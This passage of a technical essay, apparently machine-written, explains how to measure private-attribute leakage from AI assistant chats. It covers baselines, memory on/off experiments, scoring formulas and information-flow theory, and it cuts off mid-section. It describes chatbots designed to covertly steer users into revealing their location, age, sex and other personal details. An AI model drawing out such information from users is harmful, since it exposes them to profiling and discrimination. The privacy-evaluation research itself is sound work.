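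Simulated users can also have the wrong demographic proportions, especially if a language model invents them. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), several models wrote personas from answers to a personality test. The personas were 28 to 32 years old on average and lived mostly in major US cities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced more women than men, two Llama models produced more men, and 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary. An attacker that could answer only "male" or "female", as in the study of ChatGPT histories, would be wrong about all the non-binary personas.

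The personas' ages and locations are a bigger concern because they match what attackers tend to assume. A model that guesses that fluent English speakers are young Americans would be right about many of the personas but wrong about many of the donors in Nigeria and Pakistan, so the simulation would overstate how well the attack works on real people.

Drawing profiles from survey records, as Kaneko and colleagues did, avoids invented proportions. An evaluator who already has the wrong mix can calculate the attacker's recall for each value and average the results, weighted by the real proportions, as the table above does. That correction assumes that recall for each value stays the same, which may not be true. The attacker's recall for men was 0.97 among the Indian donors and 0.89 in the full group.

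### Whether a lucky guess counts

There is a serious objection to subtracting any prior. If an insurer correctly infers from someone's recipes that they have diabetes, it makes no difference to that person whether the insurer relied on good evidence or a stereotype. Jayaraman and Evans accept that a person harmed by an attack on a trained model doesn't care where the inference came from. They also note that population statistics are often not public, so a model that reveals them can create a risk. A large set of leaked chats could likewise show an adversary what a service's users are like and improve its guesses about each of them.

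They still want researchers to separate the two sources, because the remedies differ. In one experiment, they retrained the model without the hospital patients who were most exposed, about 39 on average. About 23 of them were still exposed, because the model had learned the same patterns from other people. Likewise, telling the assistant less won't protect a user from a guess based on the typical user, and neither will a more discreet assistant.

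Counting every correct guess as leakage would also be absurd, because always answering "man" would "expose" 66% of the ChatGPT donors without anyone opening their histories. The raw success rate measures how many people an adversary could label correctly, while the gain over a strong prior measures how much the conversations contributed. Neither measures the harm of wrong guesses. Zaman and Garimella point out that companies could use inferred profiles to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing, and a woman mistaken for a man could lose out even though her transcript counts as a failed attack.

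## Choosing the comparison conversations

Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that steered conversations to find out users' location, age and sex. It held 224 conversations with simulated users, who were built from 20 profiles and instructed not to reveal these attributes. The chatbot guessed 59.2% of the attributes correctly (60.3% of locations, 49.6% of ages and 67.9% of sexes). The researchers ran no conversations with an ordinary chatbot for comparison, so the score doesn't show how much the steering contributed.

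In one conversation, the simulated user was a 61-year-old retired man in Auckland, who opened by complaining in slangy English about his weeds. Before replying, the chatbot noted that he was probably a man and that his English sounded British, Australian or New Zealand. It then brought up the weather and learned that it was winter where he lived. When it asked about local landscapes and trails, he named the Waitakere Ranges, near Auckland. At the end, its top guesses for his sex and city were right, but its top guess for his age was 35.

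The chatbot guessed the user's sex without steering the conversation. Its questions seem to have drawn out his city, but an ordinary assistant might also ask a gardener about the local climate. To separate the effect of the hidden task from that of ordinary conversation, the researchers could have given the same users and opening messages to a chatbot with the same public task, being an engaging conversational partner, but no hidden task. A separate attacker would then have to read both sets of transcripts, because an ordinary chatbot doesn't write down guesses about its users.

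An easier check is to give the attacker only the opening messages, which shows what users reveal before the assistant has any influence. But this check counts everything they reveal afterwards as the assistant's effect, even though most people would have told any assistant more as the conversation went on.

The meaning of a difference depends on what the evaluator keeps the same:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
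|---|---|
| The opening messages alone | Everything that came out after the assistant's first reply |
| The same users and requests with another assistant | What the tested assistant drew out beyond what the other one did |
| The same assistant with one feature switched off | What that feature drew out |
| The same assistant and user without one private fact | What that fact put into the text |

### The same assistant without its memory

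Kaneko and colleagues switched off only the assistant's access to its memory. Each of their 300 simulated users made the same 80 requests to the versions with and without memory. The version without memory began every session with no information about the user, but the researchers still recorded its sessions, and the attacker read the full record. Without that record, the experiment would only have shown that a stored record reveals more than no record.

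After 80 sessions, the attacker had correctly inferred these shares of the 24 attributes:

| Assistant | With memory | Without memory | Excess leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% | 5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% | 8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

In each row, the attacker is the same model as the assistant, so we can compare the two versions of an assistant, but not one assistant with another. Terra's users may have revealed more than Luna's, or Terra may be better at guessing. Stronger attackers from other developers also found a gap for all four assistants.

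The gap took many sessions to appear. The Qwen3.8-27B version with memory leaked less at first, so an evaluator who stopped after 20 sessions might have concluded that memory protects users.

The first session served as a placebo. The memory was still empty, so both versions received identical inputs, and only chance or a fault in the set-up could make their results differ. Users stated an attribute's value in 14.3% of their messages to the version with memory and 13.9% of their messages to the version without it. In the later sessions, after the assistant's first reply, the figures were 18.5% and 12.1%.

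An evaluation with only one session per user has no such placebo, but the evaluator can create one by running the comparison assistant twice and treating one run as the tested assistant. The excess should be close to zero. If it is 3 points, an excess of 4 points for the tested assistant is little evidence of leakage.

### How memory drew more out of users

In 38.1% of its replies, the version with memory mentioned something about the user that came only from an earlier session. For instance, a user mentions changing shifts, the assistant treats this as known in a later session, and the user confirms it and adds a new detail. The summary of that later session then includes both the shift change and the new detail.

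Users confirmed something the assistant had mentioned about them 3.0 times per 1,000 words with memory and 1.2 times without. These extra confirmations explain most of the difference in how often users stated a value (6.4 times per 1,000 words with memory and 4.4 without). Memory mainly led users to state attributes they had previously only hinted at, which they did 1.5 times per 100 messages with memory and 0.7 times without. For attributes they had never hinted at, the rates were almost the same (0.6 and 0.5).

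The version without memory more often asked open questions about attributes (in 14.2% of replies, against 10.7% for the version with memory) and more often made unfounded assumptions about the user (10.9% against 7.1%). Both behaviors drew out information and raised its leakage, so the excess of 5 to 8 points is a net figure.

Kaneko and colleagues also made a much narrower comparison by changing a single reply. They took replies from the version with memory that mentioned an attribute, and had the simulated user respond to three versions of each:

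| Version of the reply | User's next message states a value |
|---|---|
| Original | 20.3% |
| Original with the mentions removed | 16.8% |
| New reply written without memory | 15.9% |

Removing the mentions accounts for 3.5 of the 4.4 points between the original and the reply written without memory.

However, comparing single replies misses effects that build up. In another test, the researchers picked some attributes at random and removed every mention of them from the assistant's replies for ten sessions. If each mention had affected only the user's next message, users would have newly stated about 9 fewer of every 1,000 attributes, but they stated 21 fewer (37 instead of 58). The single-reply comparison captured less than half of this effect because a mention also made later mentions more likely. Removing the mentions also reduced the number of attributes the attacker newly inferred,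 from 96 per 1,000 to 58.

Declining to answer didn't reliably protect users either. Among simulated users told not to state their attributes, when the assistant mentioned citizenship, non-citizens declined to discuss it 24% of the time and citizens 5%. As in the health insurance example earlier, the attacker's guesses leaned towards the sensitive answer after a refusal.

An assistant that raises sensitive subjects more often can therefore leak more, even if its users never state their attributes. With these users, the version with memory mentioned attributes more often, and a larger share of the reactions were refusals (8% compared with 5%).

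### Switching memory on and off for real people

A person can't have the same first conversation with two assistants, as a simulated user can, so Kaneko and colleagues switched the assistant's memory on and off in blocks of five sessions in their pilot with eight people. Half of the participants began with memory on. All participants brought requests from their own lives and were told not to state any of eight attributes.

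The attacker got 38 attributes right at some point. It first got 31 of them right during a session with memory on and seven during a session with memory off, and every participant had more in the memory-on group. The starting order made little difference, with a split of 16 to 4 for those who began with memory on and 15 to 3 for those who began with it off. Seven of the eight participants had at least one correctly inferred attribute that they didn't remember stating.

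The assistant mentioned the eight attributes 214 times with memory on and 54 times with it off. Like the simulated users, people usually didn't correct these mentions.

The blocks were not fully separate, because the attacker read a record of everything so far, including earlier blocks. A guess that first became correct with memory on could rest partly on something the person wrote while memory was off. Participants also brought different requests to each block. The pilot is therefore better evidence that memory increases leakage than it is of the size of the increase.

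### People assigned at random

Random assignment, as in the 502-person trial by Zhan and colleagues, avoids this carry-over because each person talks to only one assistant. The researchers built twelve chatbots by combining three open models with four sets of instructions. One set produced ordinary chatbots, and the other three produced chatbots that asked for personal details bluntly, after helping with the user's request, or sympathetically.

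The study paired every model with every set of instructions, so differences between the models can't explain differences in results between the instructions. The largest model drew out significantly more personal information than the two smaller ones, so comparing a large data-seeking chatbot with a small ordinary one would have mixed the effect of the model with the effect of the instructions.

The researchers used a language model to count the personal details in each conversation across 103 categories. The count was close to zero for most people who talked to an ordinary chatbot, but over 90% of those who talked to a data-seeking one disclosed something. People disclosed similar amounts of personal information to the blunt chatbots and to those that helped first, and less to the sympathetic ones.

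No attacker tried to infer anything from these conversations. People may have given the ordinary chatbots cues that the count missed, so an attacker might find a smaller gap between the ordinary and data-seeking chatbots.

The count also included lies. The researchers checked a sample of people who admitted giving false details and could confirm it for 40. Of these, 33 had talked to a blunt or help-first chatbot, four to a sympathetic one and three to an ordinary one. If a 40-year-old man says he is 25 and the attacker guesses 25, the evaluator will record no leak. Scoring the same conversations with an attacker might therefore shrink or eliminate the blunt chatbots' lead over the sympathetic ones.

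Zhan and colleagues could run this test because the recruitment platform had records of participants' age, gender, country, ethnicity, and employment and student status. The team decided not to publish the conversations after finding that it could not reliably remove identifying details, so other researchers can't run the test on them.

People who leave a trial can also bias the comparison. The researchers excluded 30 people for interacting too little with their chatbot. If prying had put these people off, excluding them would leave the data-seeking chatbots with users who were more willing to share than people in general. The final groups were all about the same size (40 to 45 people), so this probably had little effect. An evaluator should still report how many people dropped out of each group.

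In a separate test, the researchers offered 50 new participants an optional form, supposedly to personalise a chatbot. Only 12 (24%) entered any personal information, compared with 97.5% and 93% of people in two of the data-seeking groups. This comparison tests what a conversation adds to an open request for the same kind of information. It doesn't show how much people would have disclosed to an ordinary assistant.

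### The same assistant without the private fact

Huang and colleagues made their comparison conversations by removing a private fact from the assistant's memory and keeping the assistant, user and task the same. They invented ten users, each with 27 remembered statements about topics such as work, hobbies and shopping. For each of ten sensitive attributes, they wrote three more statements that pointed to it, such as a tax record listing insulin. The assistant answered ten routine requests for each user, with and without each attribute's three statements. After the researchers excluded implausible cases, such as pregnancy in a man, 950 combinations of user, attribute and request remained.

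In one case, a coordinator asked a user with type 1 diabetes to confirm the dates of a conference trip and mention any special needs for the hotel. GPT-6.1 Sol's reply included a request for a refrigerator to store insulin, and the attacker's first guess was diabetes. When the researchers removed the three statements about diabetes and sampled five replies, the attacker guessed only a vegetarian diet from each one. The diabetes guess therefore came from those statements.

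Removing the fact also changes the right answer. A guess of diabetes is a hit when the statements are present and a false alarm when they are absent. An attacker that always guessed diabetes would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, so subtracting one from the other would correctly give zero.

Some tasks can't be done without revealing the fact. The researchers excluded these using what they call necessity labels:

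1. Three language models read each of the 300 different memory statements and noted any firm constraint it contained, such as a time when the user was busy. They found constraints in 66 statements.
2. For each of the 66 statements and each of the ten requests, the same models judged whether a reply had to deal with the constraint. They agreed on 624 of the 660 pairs, and the researchers decided the other 36 by hand.
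3. If a request made any of an attribute's three statements necessary, the researchers didn't score that attribute for that request.

This excluded only two of the 100 pairs of attribute and request. The labels rest on a narrow definition of what a task requires. In the conference example, the models labeled insulin and the user's vegetarian diet as unnecessary to the reply, even though the coordinator had asked about special needs and the hotel served breakfast. A person with diabetes might well want a refrigerator for their insulin, but Huang and colleagues respond that the assistant could have asked for one without mentioning medication. A leak in their results therefore means the reply revealed more than the task required, whether or not the user minded.

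The researchers ran the test with ordinary instructions and again with an added instruction not to overshare. The table gives the results without and then with the added instruction, and its leakage figures again reflect the worst of five replies:

| Assistant | Attribute named outright | Attacker's first guess, after subtraction | Replies that met the task's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 35.8% → 21.0% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
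| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 23.5% → 14.6% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 16.6% → 13.0% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 53.7% → 23.9% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 59.7% → 33.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

Across all five assistants, the instruction removed between about a fifth and just over half of the inferential leakage.

The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker saw. Its formal definition includes both the incoming request and the reply, but the description of the experiment and the attacker's prompt include only the reply. The subtraction is fair either way, because the attacker had the same kind of text with and without the private statements. But the rates might be different for a real recipient, who would know what they had asked. For example, an unprompted request for a refrigerator might tell them more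 than one that answered a question about special needs.

An evaluator can adapt this design to chats by giving a simulated user the same profile with and without diabetes. This measures what the condition put into the conversation, no matter who brought it up. To isolate the assistant's contribution, the evaluator also has to vary the assistant. Suppose the attacker names diabetes at these rates:

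| | User has diabetes | User doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested assistant | 40% | 12% | 28 points |
| Comparison assistant | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

Among users with diabetes, the excess leakage is 10 points. But the attacker also names diabetes more often for the tested assistant's users who don't have it, perhaps because that assistant brings up blood sugar whenever someone asks about food. Subtracting these extra false alarms leaves an excess of 3 points.

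### Conversations of different lengths

Cutting both sets of conversations to the same length can hide leakage, because a longer conversation gives the attacker more to read. In the worked example from the start, the attacker named 46% of occupations from the tested conversations and 37% from the comparison conversations. Suppose users sent ten messages to the tested assistant and five to the other one. If the evaluator keeps only the first five messages of each conversation, the attacker might get 38% right from the tested ones, and the excess would fall from 9 points to 1.

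Whether this correction is fair depends on why the tested conversations were longer. If their users had harder tasks, the assistant may not have caused the extra leakage. But if both assistants had the same users and requests, the tested assistant probably made the conversations longer, for example by ending every reply with a question. In that case, the correction removed 8 points of the effect the evaluator wanted to measure.

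The main score should therefore use whole conversations. The shortened ones still help determine whether the excess comes from more text or more revealing text. Length alone is also a poor guide to risk. In Wang and colleagues' study of mental health chats, exposure was not concentrated in the longer conversations.

Sometimes an assistant keeps a conversation going after it should have fully answered the user's request. *Asking Forever* (2026) calls this turn amplification and detects it by having a language model judge, after each turn, whether the assistant has completely answered the original question. An evaluator could use the same judgement to separate the leakage that occurs before the answer is complete from the leakage that occurs after. If the attacker gets 39% of occupations right at the point where the answer is complete and 46% at the end, the last 7 points came from conversation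 that the request didn't need. The method is less useful when the user just wants company, because there is no clear point when that request is complete.

The evaluator should also report leakage per word, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose users in the worked example wrote 400 words to the tested assistant and 200 to the other. The attacker's gain over the prior was 26 points for the tested assistant, or 65 points per 1,000 words, and 17 points for the other, or 85 points per 1,000 words. The tested assistant therefore leaked more per conversation but less per word.

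Total leakage matters more to the user than the rate, since someone who obtains the transcript gets all of it. Rates based on an attacker's accuracy also tend to fall as conversations get longer, because the attacker can discover each attribute only once. In Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories, the attacker could identify most users' countries from the first 5% of each history. A rate that counts statements is easier to interpret, because users can repeat them.

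In the memory experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, users stated values more often to the versions with memory, both per session and per 1,000 words. They wrote 12% to 14% fewer words per session to these versions, but at the average session lengths, they made roughly 1.4 value statements per session with memory and 1.1 without. The attacker inferred more from the version with memory even though its users wrote less, so the amount they wrote can't explain the gap.

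The researchers also had to allow for when in a session each message came. Sessions without memory had more turns, so a larger share of their messages came late, when users may state more or less than they do earlier. They calculated separate rates for the second, third, fourth and later messages, then averaged them using the same weights for both versions.

A similar problem arises when an evaluator compares two assistants at a fixed point, such as after the eighth message. If one assistant usually finishes sooner, the people still talking to it may be those with the most complicated problems. The evaluator can avoid this by including conversations that have already ended, using the attacker's last guess for each.

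### Baselines that ask too much or help too little

An excess close to zero may mean that the tested assistant doesn't pry, or that the comparison assistant pries just as much. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, people disclosed noticeably more to all three kinds of data-seeking chatbot than to the ordinary ones. If the blunt chatbots were the baseline instead, those that helped first would look normal, and the sympathetic ones would seem to protect privacy because people told them less than they told the blunt ones.

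*Power of Words* (2025) used a baseline chatbot that also sought personal information, but without special communication strategies. This baseline is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the strategies, which roughly tripled disclosure among the 84 participants when the chatbot sought specific details. A comparison with an assistant that didn't seek information would probably have shown a larger increase, because it would also have included the effect of asking.

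A good default baseline is the same model with plain instructions, because any difference comes from how the developer set up the assistant. Adding a competing assistant shows whether the model itself generates unusually many probing questions. The evaluator should choose both baselines before seeing any scores and report the leakage for each, so that readers can tell whether the tested assistant looks good only because a baseline leaks a lot.

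A baseline assistant can also leak little because it is unhelpful. If it refuses most health questions, its users may leave after one message, and any assistant that answers will seem to leak more. The evaluator therefore needs to measure how helpful each assistant was. Comparing only the requests that both assistants handled well is a useful extra check, but those requests may be mostly easy ones.

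When Huang and colleagues gave assistants ordinary instructions, the two that met the tasks' needs most often also leaked the most, and the two that met them least often leaked the least. But telling the assistants not to overshare reduced leakage by 4 to 30 points, while the share of replies that met the task's needs fell by at most 2.3 points, so much of the leakage was evidently unnecessary for the tasks.

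Kaneko and colleagues found something similar with their instruction not to bring up users' attributes. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for how well they fitted what the user had said in earlier sessions. The averages for the two open models were:

| Version of the assistant | Leakage | Helpfulness | Fit with earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
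| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

If the baseline is the version without memory, a developer can defend the extra 5 points of leakage as a tradeoff for a more helpful assistant. That defence is much weaker if the baseline is the version with the instruction, because the excess is still 5 points but users gain only a slightly better fit with earlier sessions.

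## Turning guesses into a leakage score

The evaluator now has the attacker's answers for the tested conversations, for the comparison conversations and without any conversation, and has to reduce them to a number. The examples so far have mostly used accuracy, which doesn't change when the right answer becomes more likely but stays in second place, as in the nurse example.

In the formulas below, p is the probability the attacker assigns to the true value after reading the conversation, and π is the probability it assigns to that value without reading the conversation.

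| Score | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | Share of first guesses right with the conversation − share right without it | The true value moves into first place |
| Top-k accuracy | Share of users whose true value is among the k best guesses | The true value moves into the first k places |
| Normalised gain | (p − π) / (1 − π) | The attacker covers more of the remaining distance to certainty |
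| Gain in log score | log₂(p / π), in bits | The probability multiplies, with one bit for each doubling |
| Gain in Brier score | (1 − π)² − (1 − p)² | Large errors shrink |
| AUC | Chance that a random man gets a higher probability of "man" than a random woman | The attacker ranks people in the right order |

The evaluator averages the normalised, log and Brier gains over all users. The scores can disagree even about a single user:

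| Probability of the true value | Difference | Normalised gain | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3.32 bits | 0.17 |
| 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2.00 bits | 0.45 |
| 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 bits | 0.24 |
| 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.12 bits | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same normalised gain because each rise covers four fifths of the distance to certainty. Measured in bits, the first of these rises is about seven times as large as the second. The log score is highest in the top row, where the probability grew tenfold, even though the attacker still gives the true value a low probability.

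These differences matter because adversaries use guesses differently. Someone who can check many suspects one by one benefits greatly from a rise from 1% to 10%. A blackmailer who acts only when nearly certain might ignore that rise but act on one from 90% to 98%.

### Normalising by the room left to improve

Evaluators can apply the normalised formula to accuracies as well as probabilities. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022) does this for attacks on artificial datasets made from real people's records. It compares the attack's success on those people with its success on a control group whose records were not used to make the dataset. In its example, the attack succeeds 90% of the time on those people and 80% of the time on the control group. The largest possible improvement over 80% is 20 points, so the risk is 10/20, or 0.5.

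The same calculation for the occupation example, with 46% for the tested conversations and 37% for the comparison conversations, gives 9/63, or 14%. Dividing instead by the 80 points between the 20% prior and 100% gives 9/80, or 11%, so a report should state which baseline it used. The log score avoids this choice because the prior cancels out when the comparison gain is subtracted from the tested gain, leaving log₂(p for the tested conversation / p for the comparison conversation).

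*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* recommends normalised differences. A rise from 10% to 30% and one from 75% to 95% are both 20 points, but the second seems much worse for privacy. Their normalised scores are 0.22 and 0.80. However, a rise from 99% to 99.9%, which could easily be measurement error, scores 0.90. To address this, the paper replaces each measured rate with the midpoint of its confidence interval, so no rate can exceed 95% if the interval is 10 points wide.

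### Log score, Brier score and confidence

The log and Brier scores both penalise misplaced confidence. Suppose an attacker guesses between two equally common values, is right 65% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure. Its average log score is 0.56 bits worse than a coin toss. If the evaluator corrects the attacker's confidence to 65%, the score becomes 0.07 bits better than a coin toss. The guesses are the same in both cases, but judging by the uncorrected score, reading the conversations seems to have made the attacker worse off.

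An evaluator who uses either score should therefore correct the attacker's confidence first, as described earlier. The log score also gives an infinite penalty when the true value has a probability of zero, which would happen if, for example, the attacker never named it in 20 runs. Evaluators usually avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but the minimum they choose then affects the average. The Brier error, (1 − p)², doesn't need a minimum because it never exceeds 1.

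That short Brier formula works for attributes with two values. Attributes with more values need the full version, which adds up the squared errors for all of them. With the short formula, an attacker could improve its expected score on these attributes by reporting probabilities that differ from its actual estimates.

### Ranked guesses and ranked people

If the attacker gets three guesses, the baseline should be the accuracy of always guessing the three most common values. Suppose the three most common occupations account for 20%, 12% and 9% of users. Guessing all three would be right for 41% of users without reading any conversation, so subtracting only the 20% for a single guess would overstate the attacker's gain from the transcripts.

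Huang and colleagues allowed for this in their subtraction. Using three guesses instead of one raised leakage by only 1.6 to 5 points across their five assistants and two sets of instructions, so one guess was evidently enough in most cases where three exposed the attribute.

AUC measures how well the attacker ranks people by their probability of having a given value, rather than how well it ranks the possible values for each person. Suppose the attacker gives two men probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 of being men, and two women 0.85 and 0.60. It labels all four people as men, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as always answering "man". But both men rank above both women, so the AUC is 1, the highest possible. An adversary who knew the attacker was biased toward "man" could label only people above 0.87 as men and get all four right.

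AUC therefore ignores a bias that affects everyone equally. Stereotypes that depend on the topic, such as associating Linux with men, still affect it because they change the ranking. AUC also compares only two values at a time, so an attribute with many values, such as occupation, would need many separate comparisons.

For most evaluations of assistants, the easiest main score to explain is the attacker's accuracy when it must always guess. The Brier score can then detect changes in the attacker's confidence, and AUC can show whether the attacker separates two groups even if it tends to favor one of them.

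### Attackers that are sure about a few people

An attacker might be right about a few people and have no idea about everyone else. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* cites a study of Netflix data in which the attacker was highly confident about only two of 50 people. An average over all 50 could suggest little leakage even though those two people were exposed.

The paper combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right. The other, which the paper calls recall, is the share of people for whom the attacker gives an answer, so "coverage" is a clearer name here. Its composite score is:

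precision × (1 − (log₁₀ coverage / log₁₀ minimum coverage)^α)

The evaluator chooses the minimum coverage and α, which controls how quickly low coverage reduces the score. Below the minimum, the score is the coverage. With a minimum of one in 10,000 and α = 3, an attacker that answers for 10% of people and is always right scores 0.98, while one that answers for everybody and is right 10% of the time scores 0.10. The ordinary F1 formula would give both 0.18, although only the first attacker's answers show who has been exposed.

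The authors acknowledge that treating such different attacks as equivalent at some exchange rate may not make intuitive sense. For transcripts, an evaluator could avoid the exchange rate by reporting the attacker's accuracy both on all guesses and on the tenth made with the most confidence. The evaluator would need to report both figures for the comparison conversations too.

### What an ideal attacker could learn

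Quantitative information flow is a theory in computer security of how much a system's output reveals about a secret. It starts by assuming an attacker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always makes the best guess. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the theory's main definitions. For chat transcripts, the secret is the user's attribute and the output is the conversation.

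Suppose there are 100 users with three occupations, and conversations differ only in whether they mention night shifts, school holidays or neither:

| | Night shifts | School holidays | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 24 | 2 | 14 | 40 |
| Teacher | 1 | 18 | 16 | 35 |
| Driver | 10 | 2 | 13 | 25 |

1. Without a conversation, the best guess is "nurse", which is right for 40 users. The prior vulnerability is therefore 0.40.
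2. With a conversation, the best guess is the largest number in each column: "nurse" after night shifts, "teacher" after school holidays and "teacher" after neither. These are right for 24 + 18 + 16 = 58 users, so the posterior vulnerability is 0.58.
3. The additive leakage is 0.58 − 0.40, or 18 points. This is the ideal attacker's gain over the prior.
4. The multiplicative leakage is 0.58 / 0.40 = 1.45. Its base-2 logarithm, 0.54 bits, is the min-entropy leakage.

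*Bayes Security* (2020) uses the chance of a wrong guess instead of a right one. In the example, that chance falls from 0.60 to 0.42, a ratio of 0.70. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives 0.30, which is the normalised gain from the earlier formula (0.18 / 0.60). According to the paper, the ratios for right and wrong guesses can change by very different amounts. If the chance of a right guess rises from 1% to 10%, that is a tenfold increase, but the chance of a wrong guess falls only from 99% to 90%.

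Min-entropy leakage assumes an attacker who gets one guess. An older approach uses mutual information, the earlier measure of how much two attributes overlap. The mutual information between the attribute and the conversation equals the ideal attacker's average gain in log score. In the example, mutual information is 0.33 bits and min-entropy leakage is 0.54 bits, so two results in bits may not be comparable. A difference in accuracy is a third quantity, and Xu and colleagues call their ExcessGain a proxy for mutual information, not an equivalent.

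Entropy, on which mutual information is based, can also make an attribute seem harder to guess than it is. Suppose half of a service's users live in one city and the others are spread evenly over 1,000 towns. An attacker who always guesses the city would be right half the time. But the entropy is about 6 bits, the same as for an even choice among 63 places, where a single guess would be right less than 2% of the time.

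### Why a real attacker measures from below

In the example, no real attacker can average more than 58 correct guesses, because the ideal attacker already makes the best guess in every column. A language model that associates night shifts with drivers would get 10 + 18 + 16 = 44 right, so the evaluator would measure a leakage of 4 points instead of 18.

Romanelli and Palamidessi divide the possible error into two parts. The first is the real attacker's shortfall from the ideal attacker, which is never negative. The second is sampling error, which can raise or lower the estimate, so a small sample may still overstate what the conversations reveal. They train an attacker on many pairs of secrets and outputs, and show that with suitable methods both parts shrink as the data grow. A language model with a fixed prompt doesn't learn from the evaluation data, so more conversations reduce the sampling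 error but not the shortfall.

Excess leakage doesn't have even this one-sided guarantee, because the attacker may miss more cues in one set of conversations than in the other. Suppose an ideal attacker would get 58% right from either assistant's conversations, while the real one gets 56% from the tested conversations and 44% from the comparison conversations. The measured excess is 12 points, but the true excess is zero. If the attacker had missed more cues in the tested conversations instead, the measured excess would have been too low.

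### What a guess is worth to the attacker

A gain function, g(w, x), assigns a value to making guess or decision w when the truth is x. It generalises counting correct guesses, which gives every correct guess the same value. Romanelli and Palamidessi credit this generalisation to Alvim and colleagues.

Suppose the adversary is a company that sells nurses' uniforms. An advertisement earns it 5 dollars if the recipient is a nurse and loses it 3 dollars otherwise. Without the conversations, advertising to all 100 users in the table would earn 40 × 5 − 60 × 3 = 20 dollars. With the conversations, the company would advertise only to the 35 people who mentioned night shifts and earn 24 × 5 − 11 × 3 = 87 dollars.

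The conversations therefore make the company's best strategy more than four times as profitable, although they multiply the number of correct occupation guesses by only 1.45. The company earns nothing extra by telling teachers from drivers.

Several of the scores above are special cases of a gain function. Top-k accuracy gives a gain of 1 whenever the true value is among the k guesses. Partial credit for location gives a larger gain the closer the guess is to the right place. A gain function describes the attacker's benefit, which may be quite different from the user's harm. The nurses might not mind the advertisements, but a person whose employer learns of an illness could lose far more than the employer gains.

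### Information that a limited reader can use

The theory can be unhelpful because its ideal attacker has unlimited knowledge and computing power. Such an attacker would learn as much from an encrypted message as from the original, since both contain the same information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead measures what a restricted class of predictors can learn from a text.

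They call the class V. For each predictor in it, they take the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true value, and keep the lowest average any predictor achieves. They do this once without the text and once with it:

usable information = lowest average without the text − lowest average with the text

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. When a message is encrypted and no predictor in V can break the encryption, the encrypted message has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some.

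When a user complains about a hook turn and the assistant replies "since you're in Melbourne", an ideal attacker learns nothing new if the assistant worked that out from the complaint, so under the first definition the assistant leaked nothing. A weaker attacker who had never heard of hook turns learns the city from the reply, which counts as substantial leakage under the second definition. The second definition is closer to what the people who might obtain the chat could do with it.

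Usable information is never negative, because the class must include predictors that ignore the text. But the gain for a single user, log₂(p / π), can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this as a case in which the model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. The average gain in an evaluation can also be negative, because the evaluation uses one attacker with one prompt instead of the best predictor in a class. For the same reason, a transcript may contain more usable information than the evaluator measures.

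### The worst of several replies

Huang and colleagues counted an attribute as leaked if any of five replies revealed it, reasoning that nobody can take back a disclosure.

Suppose each reply leaks with a probability of 10%, and the attacker names the attribute from a control reply, written without the private fact, with a probability of 2%. If the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of n leaks is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the rate for one reply:

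| Number of replies | At least one leak | At least one in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 8.0 points |
| 5 | 41.0% | 9.6% | 31.3 points |
| 20 | 87.8% | 33.2% | 54.6 points |
| 100 | 100.0% | 86.7% | 13.3 points |

The same assistant appears to leak 8 points if the evaluator takes one reply and 31 if the evaluator takes the worst of five. Taking more replies doesn't always make a test more sensitive, though. With many more, nearly every control case also produces a lucky guess, so the difference from the control cases shrinks.

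A reader also can't calculate the single-reply leakage rate from the worst-of-five rate. The table assumes that every case has the same risk, but if 10% of cases always leaked and the others never did, both rates would be 10%. With an average single-reply rate of 10%, the worst-of-five rate could be anywhere from 10% to 41%, depending on how the risk varies between cases.

The number of replies scored should match the number the adversary might see. Someone who receives one email from an assistant sees one reply, so the average over single replies is the better estimate of that person's chances. Someone who obtains a year of chats sees many replies, but they come from different conversations, not repeated attempts at the same one. The worst of five replies is most useful as a stress test, reported beside the single-reply rate.

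### The swap test

Every score that depends only on the true value's probability treats an attacker who confidently believes something false as having learned nothing, or less than nothing. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a test of this weakness in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*.

The study used 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions, after software had removed identifying details. Words such as "she" still revealed many patients' sex. One editing program blacked these words out. Another, SWAP, replaced them with their opposite-sex forms, such as "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then estimated the probability of each patient's true sex from the edited text.

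The researchers' main score was the normalised gain with negative values set to zero:

clipped score = max(0, (p − π) / (1 − π))

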